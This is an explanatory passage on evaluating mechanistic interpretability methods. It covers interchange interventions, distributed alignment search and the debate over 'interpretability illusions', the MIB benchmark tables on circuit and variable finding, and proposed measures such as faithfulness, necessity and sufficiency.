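For example, suppose someone claims that the first neuron of network 1 computes OR. Then it shouldn't matter whether the neuron's value comes from the input (1, 0) or from (1, 1), since OR is 1 for both. Running the network on (1, 0) with the value from (1, 1) gives 2 − 0 = 2 instead of 1, so the claim fails. But if any output above 0.5 counts as a 1, the answer hasn't changed and the claim passes. The test result therefore depends on how precisely we measure the output.

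Interchange interventions use inputs that differ under the hypothesis, and test whether copying part of the model's state from one to the other changes the output as predicted. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space was a test of this kind. *MIB* (2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, gives an example from addition. A model should carry a 1 when it adds 17 and 25, but not when it adds 30 and 47. If some part of its state holds the carry, copying that part from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions that give the predicted output.

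To run such a test, researchers must choose which part of the state to swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds this part by training a set of directions so that swapping the state along them produces the predicted outputs as often as possible.

DAS considers only linear directions, and some limit on the mapping is necessary. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network can be matched to any algorithm, which makes the test meaningless. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) supports the linear restriction to some extent, since it reports no known case of a large language model storing one of an algorithm's variables non-linearly. However, most studies search only for variables stored linearly.

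### A direction that works for the wrong reason

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that even a linear search can mislead, using a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always 0, so the output seems to come entirely from the third.

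If we run the network on x = 1 and swap in the state from x = 5 only along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which doesn't involve the third unit, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so the swap works perfectly. However, it works because the difference between the two inputs in the first unit activates the second unit, which never happens when the network runs by itself.

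Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used DAS to look for a direction that represents which name comes first in the sentence, searching both the MLP neurons of layer 8 and the residual stream after that layer. The original study had found that this MLP layer contributes little. The table shows how much of the logit difference between the two names each swap removed. At 100%, the model on average prefers neither name.

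| What they swapped | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the output | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the residual stream, the direction still works after the part that can't affect the output is removed, but in the MLP layer it loses most of its effect. The layer's 3,072 neurons write to a stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activity have no effect on anything later. This gives DAS plenty of inactive directions to combine with an active one. The researchers show that an edit to the model's weights can work in the same way, which may explain why people can change a fact by editing layers that don't seem to store it.

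In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They apply the check in the table's last row to the toy network's third unit, the supposedly genuine one. The part of its direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that swapping along this part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the genuine direction too.

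That calculation leaves the part at its original length of 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1, as swapping along a direction requires, gives an output of 5, and the third unit passes. But the supposedly misleading direction also passes, because only one direction in this network affects the output. Either way, the check can't distinguish the two in the toy example.

Wu and colleagues make the more basic point that the toy network can be seen as copying x in two ways, since x = x − x + x. When x goes from 1 to 5, the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) adds 4 to the output, (0.71, −0.71, 0) subtracts 4, and the third unit adds 4. Makelov and colleagues agree that the choice of real path is arbitrary in the toy network, but argue that it is less arbitrary in a transformer, where treating the paths as interchangeable would mean mixing MLP neurons with the residual stream.

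Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The swap in the MLP layer changed which name the model preferred in only 4.2% of cases, while their own studies routinely reach much higher rates, such as 85%. They conclude that DAS found nothing there. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that models often spread a signal over several components, so one component that moves the logits halfway still matters. Makelov and colleagues seem to be right on the practical question, because swapping the whole MLP layer doesn't push the model towards the other name at all. If swapping a single direction inside the layer does, that effect can't show what the layer normally contributes.

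In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain more generally how part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole. They prove that when a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, to a first approximation. In the MLP layer, the direction contributes 46.7% and the whole contributes −8%, so the rest of the layer must contribute about −55%.

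The usual DAS training objective rewards ever larger effects, so it favours directions whose effect the rest of the state normally cancels. On film reviews, one direction DAS found just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the objective to match the effect of replacing the entire input, most of the excess disappeared. A larger effect is therefore not better evidence that a direction represents the concept. Swapping the whole state is a useful comparison because it involves no training.

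### Comparing methods on a benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares methods on the same models and tasks. One half of it tests how well methods find circuits. It defines faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced by its value from another input. If these give 2.8, 3.5 and 0, the faithfulness is 0.8. The benchmark measures f for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards, and averages how far it is from 1. A score of 0 is best. In a separate test, researchers trained a model to contain a known circuit and checked whether each method ranked the circuit's connections above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

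| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Easy science questions, Llama-3.1 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| The same, averaged over blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| The same, averaged over blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
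| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

Averaging over blended inputs worked best overall. Patching each connection individually measures effects exactly instead of estimating them. It did very well on GPT-2 but, surprisingly, worse than random scores on the known circuit. *MIB* suggests this may be because the method is so slow that the researchers had to run it on fewer examples. The method also tests connections one at a time, so it can miss how they work together. Whatever the cause, a method that finds faithful circuits in one model may fail to find the right connections in another.

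The other half of the benchmark tests how well methods find variables, such as the carry in addition. DAS generally did best, as expected, since it is trained to maximise the benchmark's score. When the task was to find where Llama-3.1 represents the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, DAS scored 77% on average over layers, compared with 58% for sparse autoencoder features and 46% for swapping the whole state. Sparse autoencoder features generally did no better than the model's ordinary coordinates. No method found convincing evidence of a carry, so these models may add numbers without one. DAS scored 54% in Llama-3.1, and the results for Gemma-2 were no better than chance.

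Later that year, several teams tried to improve on these results in a competition. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that the best circuit method depended on the measure. Combining several methods was best on a second score, which averages f itself and is higher for circuits that perform the task strongly. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the combination scored 2.43, compared with 1.85 for averaging over blended inputs. A score that far above 1 means the circuits favoured the right name much more strongly than the full model does, so they are not accurate copies of it. Discarding connections whose effects changed sign between samples gave circuits closer to the model on several tasks, but did badly on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, with a distance of 0.45 compared with 0.14.

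To find variables, a team added non-linear functions to DAS. In Llama-3.1, this raised the average accuracy for a city's country from 58% to 70%, but it didn't help with the carry variable. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may learn a variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, the problem Sutter and colleagues identified. The higher score is therefore hard to interpret without further checks.

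### Five measures of an explanation

No single score is enough to judge an explanation, so Barez and colleagues propose evaluating explanations on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match real effects? | correlation between scores and the effects of interventions |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified components cover? | share of inputs on which changing them has a clear effect |
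| Stability | Does the result survive small changes to the method or prompts? | agreement between random seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | performance lost without them, or kept with only them |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | improvement in people's predictions of the model's behaviour |

"Completeness" is broader here than in the IOI study. The main measures of causal validity are

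necessity = 1 − M(without S) / M(full model)

sufficiency = M(only S) / M(full model)

where S is the set of components and M measures performance. Self-repair can make the necessity score misleading. The three name movers in GPT-2 small, for example, score only 0.05, although they normally copy the name to the output.

Stability comes closest to testing whether an explanation is unique, but it can't establish uniqueness. A method might return the same circuit every time only because it always searches in the same order, even if thousands of other circuits would pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues found such alternatives in their search, but nobody can search a large model that thoroughly.

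The last dimension is utility, or how much an explanation helps people predict what the model will do on new inputs. If people are right 70% of the time with the explanation and 60% without it, its utility is 0.1. When two explanations pass every other test, researchers can look for an input on which the explanations predict different outputs and run the model on it.
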